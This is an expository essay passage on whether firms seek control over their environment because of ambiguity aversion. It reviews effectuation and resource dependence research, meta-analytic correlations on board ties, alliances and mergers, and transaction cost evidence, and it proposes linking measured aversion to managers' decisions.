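Later work on non-predictive strategy separates how hard a firm tries to predict the future from how hard it tries to control it. Someone opening a restaurant could survey the neighbourhood to estimate demand. She could also sign up a nearby office to buy 50 lunches a day before she rents a kitchen, which would leave her with less need for a forecast. In *Effectuation*, Sarasvathy (2024) describes techniques of this second kind, which use as little prediction as possible and use control itself as a strategy.

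Sarasvathy's framework comes from studies of expert entrepreneurs, and teachers now use it to train new ones. But experts are people whose ventures did well, so studying them can't show how often the same methods fail. It also can't show whether the experts disliked unknown odds, because an entrepreneur who didn't mind such odds would still welcome guaranteed sales.

Most of the field evidence on firms and control comes from research on resource dependence. In 1978, Jeffrey Pfeffer and Gerald Salancik argued that every organisation depends on others for resources such as materials, money or customers, and tries to manage that dependence. In a 2009 review of resource dependence theory, Hillman, Withers and Collins organise the research around five ways of doing this: mergers, joint ventures and similar arrangements, boards of directors, political action, and replacing executives.

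In Nienhüser's account of the theory, uncertainty in the environment affects who holds power inside an organisation, which affects who becomes an executive, and the executives decide what the organisation does. The theory doesn't treat the organisation as a single agent with an attitude to uncertainty. A company might therefore buy a supplier because an uncertain market put purchasing managers in charge, even if none of them was ambiguity averse.

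### How closely dependence and control go together

Drees and Heugens (2013), in *Synthesizing and Extending Resource Dependence Theory*, combined 157 tests of the theory. They found that organisations that depend more on others form more ties with them, and that these ties are associated with greater autonomy (freedom to decide without outside interference). In an accepted manuscript of the paper, which covers 147 of the tests, the correlation between dependence and forming a tie ranges from 0.08 for alliances to 0.17 for board ties, where the same person sits on the boards of two organisations.

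These relationships are weak. Even a correlation of 0.17 accounts for only about 3% of the differences between organisations. Drees and Heugens call the effects small, though they point out that other leading theories of organisations do no better.

The middle column of the table shows how strongly dependence predicts each arrangement, after allowing for an organisation's size, age and earlier ties. The last column shows each arrangement's correlation with autonomy.

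| Arrangement | Effect of dependence | Correlation with autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Board ties | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| Alliances | 0.08 | 0.19 |
| Joint ventures | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| Producing in-house | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| Mergers and acquisitions | 0.09 | 0.06 |

Alliances are associated with more autonomy for a company, even though they give it less control over its partner than a merger does. Joint ventures and mergers have no link to autonomy once other factors are controlled for. Drees and Heugens suggest that ownership ties up money and is hard to undo, so a company that buys a supplier becomes dependent on having chosen the right one.

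A company may depend on a supplier whose behaviour it can predict perfectly, so dependence is not the same as uncertainty. *Corporate linkages and organizational environment* (1990) examined uncertainty more directly in 147 American companies from nine groups of industries. Companies in more uncertain environments had smaller boards but more ties to other companies' boards, especially if they were performing well. This is consistent with companies using directors to manage uncertainty, but also with well-connected companies being more willing to enter uncertain markets.

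An organisation can also want control but be unable to get it. Casciaro and Piskorski examined mergers between American public companies in different industries from 1985 to 2000. They distinguished mutual dependence, where two sides need each other, from power imbalance, where one needs the other more. Mutual dependence made mergers more likely, while power imbalance made them less likely.

Gulati and Sytch (2007) summarise the reasoning behind this result. Both kinds of dependence give a company a motive to absorb its partner, but a stronger partner can resist. If the stronger side would also lose a lot if the relationship broke down, the weaker side has a better chance of overcoming that resistance. The companies with the strongest reason to escape a partner's power may therefore be the least able to do so by merging.

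Drees and Heugens, by contrast, found that power imbalance and mutual dependence had the same average correlation with forming ties, 0.10. This may be compatible with the earlier result, because they averaged over all kinds of ties. A small company can offer a powerful customer a seat on its board much more easily than it can buy that customer.

Other organisations may also react once a company has gained control. *Resource Dependence Dynamics*, a study of advertising agencies, shows that when two agencies merge, the clients they share respond. The study's hypothesis was that those clients would withdraw, depending on their alternatives. A merger can thus resolve one uncertainty and create another, which a max-min manager would have to include in the worst case.

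### What ownership can and cannot settle

Companies don't respond to every kind of uncertainty by taking control. *Organizing Around Transaction Costs*, by Crook, Combs and colleagues, combined 143 studies of how firms organise an activity. A firm can buy what it needs on the market, do the work itself, or use a hybrid such as an alliance, franchise or joint venture. According to transaction cost economics, the theory being tested, greater uncertainty should push firms from the market towards ownership, because contracts can't cover everything that might happen.

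The studies found that when firms are uncertain about a partner's conduct, because they can't see or judge how well it does its work, they tend to take closer control of that work (a correlation of 0.24). Unpredictable demand was associated with more use of hybrid arrangements (0.22) and slightly less ownership (−0.05). Uncertainty about technology had little association with either (0.06 and 0.01).

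Ownership removes some uncertainties but not others. A carmaker that buys a parts factory can inspect the work and give orders, so it no longer has to guess how carefully the parts are made. It still doesn't know how many cars people will buy, and if sales collapse, it owns an idle factory. A max-min carmaker, which judges each option by its worst case, would judge the purchase by that outcome and prefer an alliance.

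The figure for hybrids comes from only three studies and about 1,200 observations, compared with 14 studies for ownership, so the contrast is less certain than it appears. Crook and colleagues also explain the contrast without assuming that managers are averse to uncertainty. In real options theory, a manager who maximises average profit would also share the factory, because avoiding commitments that are hard to reverse lets her wait and act on what she learns.

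### Aversion, profit or market power

The same problem affects nearly all the field evidence. Suppose a bakery's average yearly flour bill could be anything from €80,000 to €120,000, and owning a mill would supply the same flour for a fixed yearly cost. A bakery that considers every figure equally likely would pay up to €100,000 a year for the mill, and a max-min bakery would pay up to €120,000. As in the five-option example, the two act differently only if the mill's yearly cost lies between those limits, and researchers seldom know a company's costs and expectations well enough to tell whether a case like this falls in that range.

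A company may also want control to gain market power. Two mills that merge can raise the price of flour even if their market was already predictable. Competition law offers a partial test of this motive. After the United States adopted new merger guidelines in 1992, dependence became a stronger predictor of board ties, alliances and joint ventures, and mergers became less profitable. Drees and Heugens suggest that mergers may have paid less because companies could no longer use them so easily to limit competition.

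The manuscript describes companies as fleeing from mergers to less regulated arrangements. Its findings support a move to those arrangements but not a move away from mergers, because the link between dependence and mergers did not weaken. The American economy also changed in other ways during the 1990s, and comparing earlier with later studies can't separate the effects of those changes from the effect of the law.

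A better test would measure ambiguity aversion and real decisions in the same people. Trautmann and Zeckhauser describe one such study, by Muthukrishnan, Wathieu and Xu (2009), in which shoppers preferred established brands to cheaper, less familiar ones that they considered equally good. The preference was strongest among those who avoided unknown odds in a simple urn task. The study links measured aversion to staying put. To link it to control, researchers could give the urn task to managers in similar companies with similar suppliers, then see which managers buy their suppliers.
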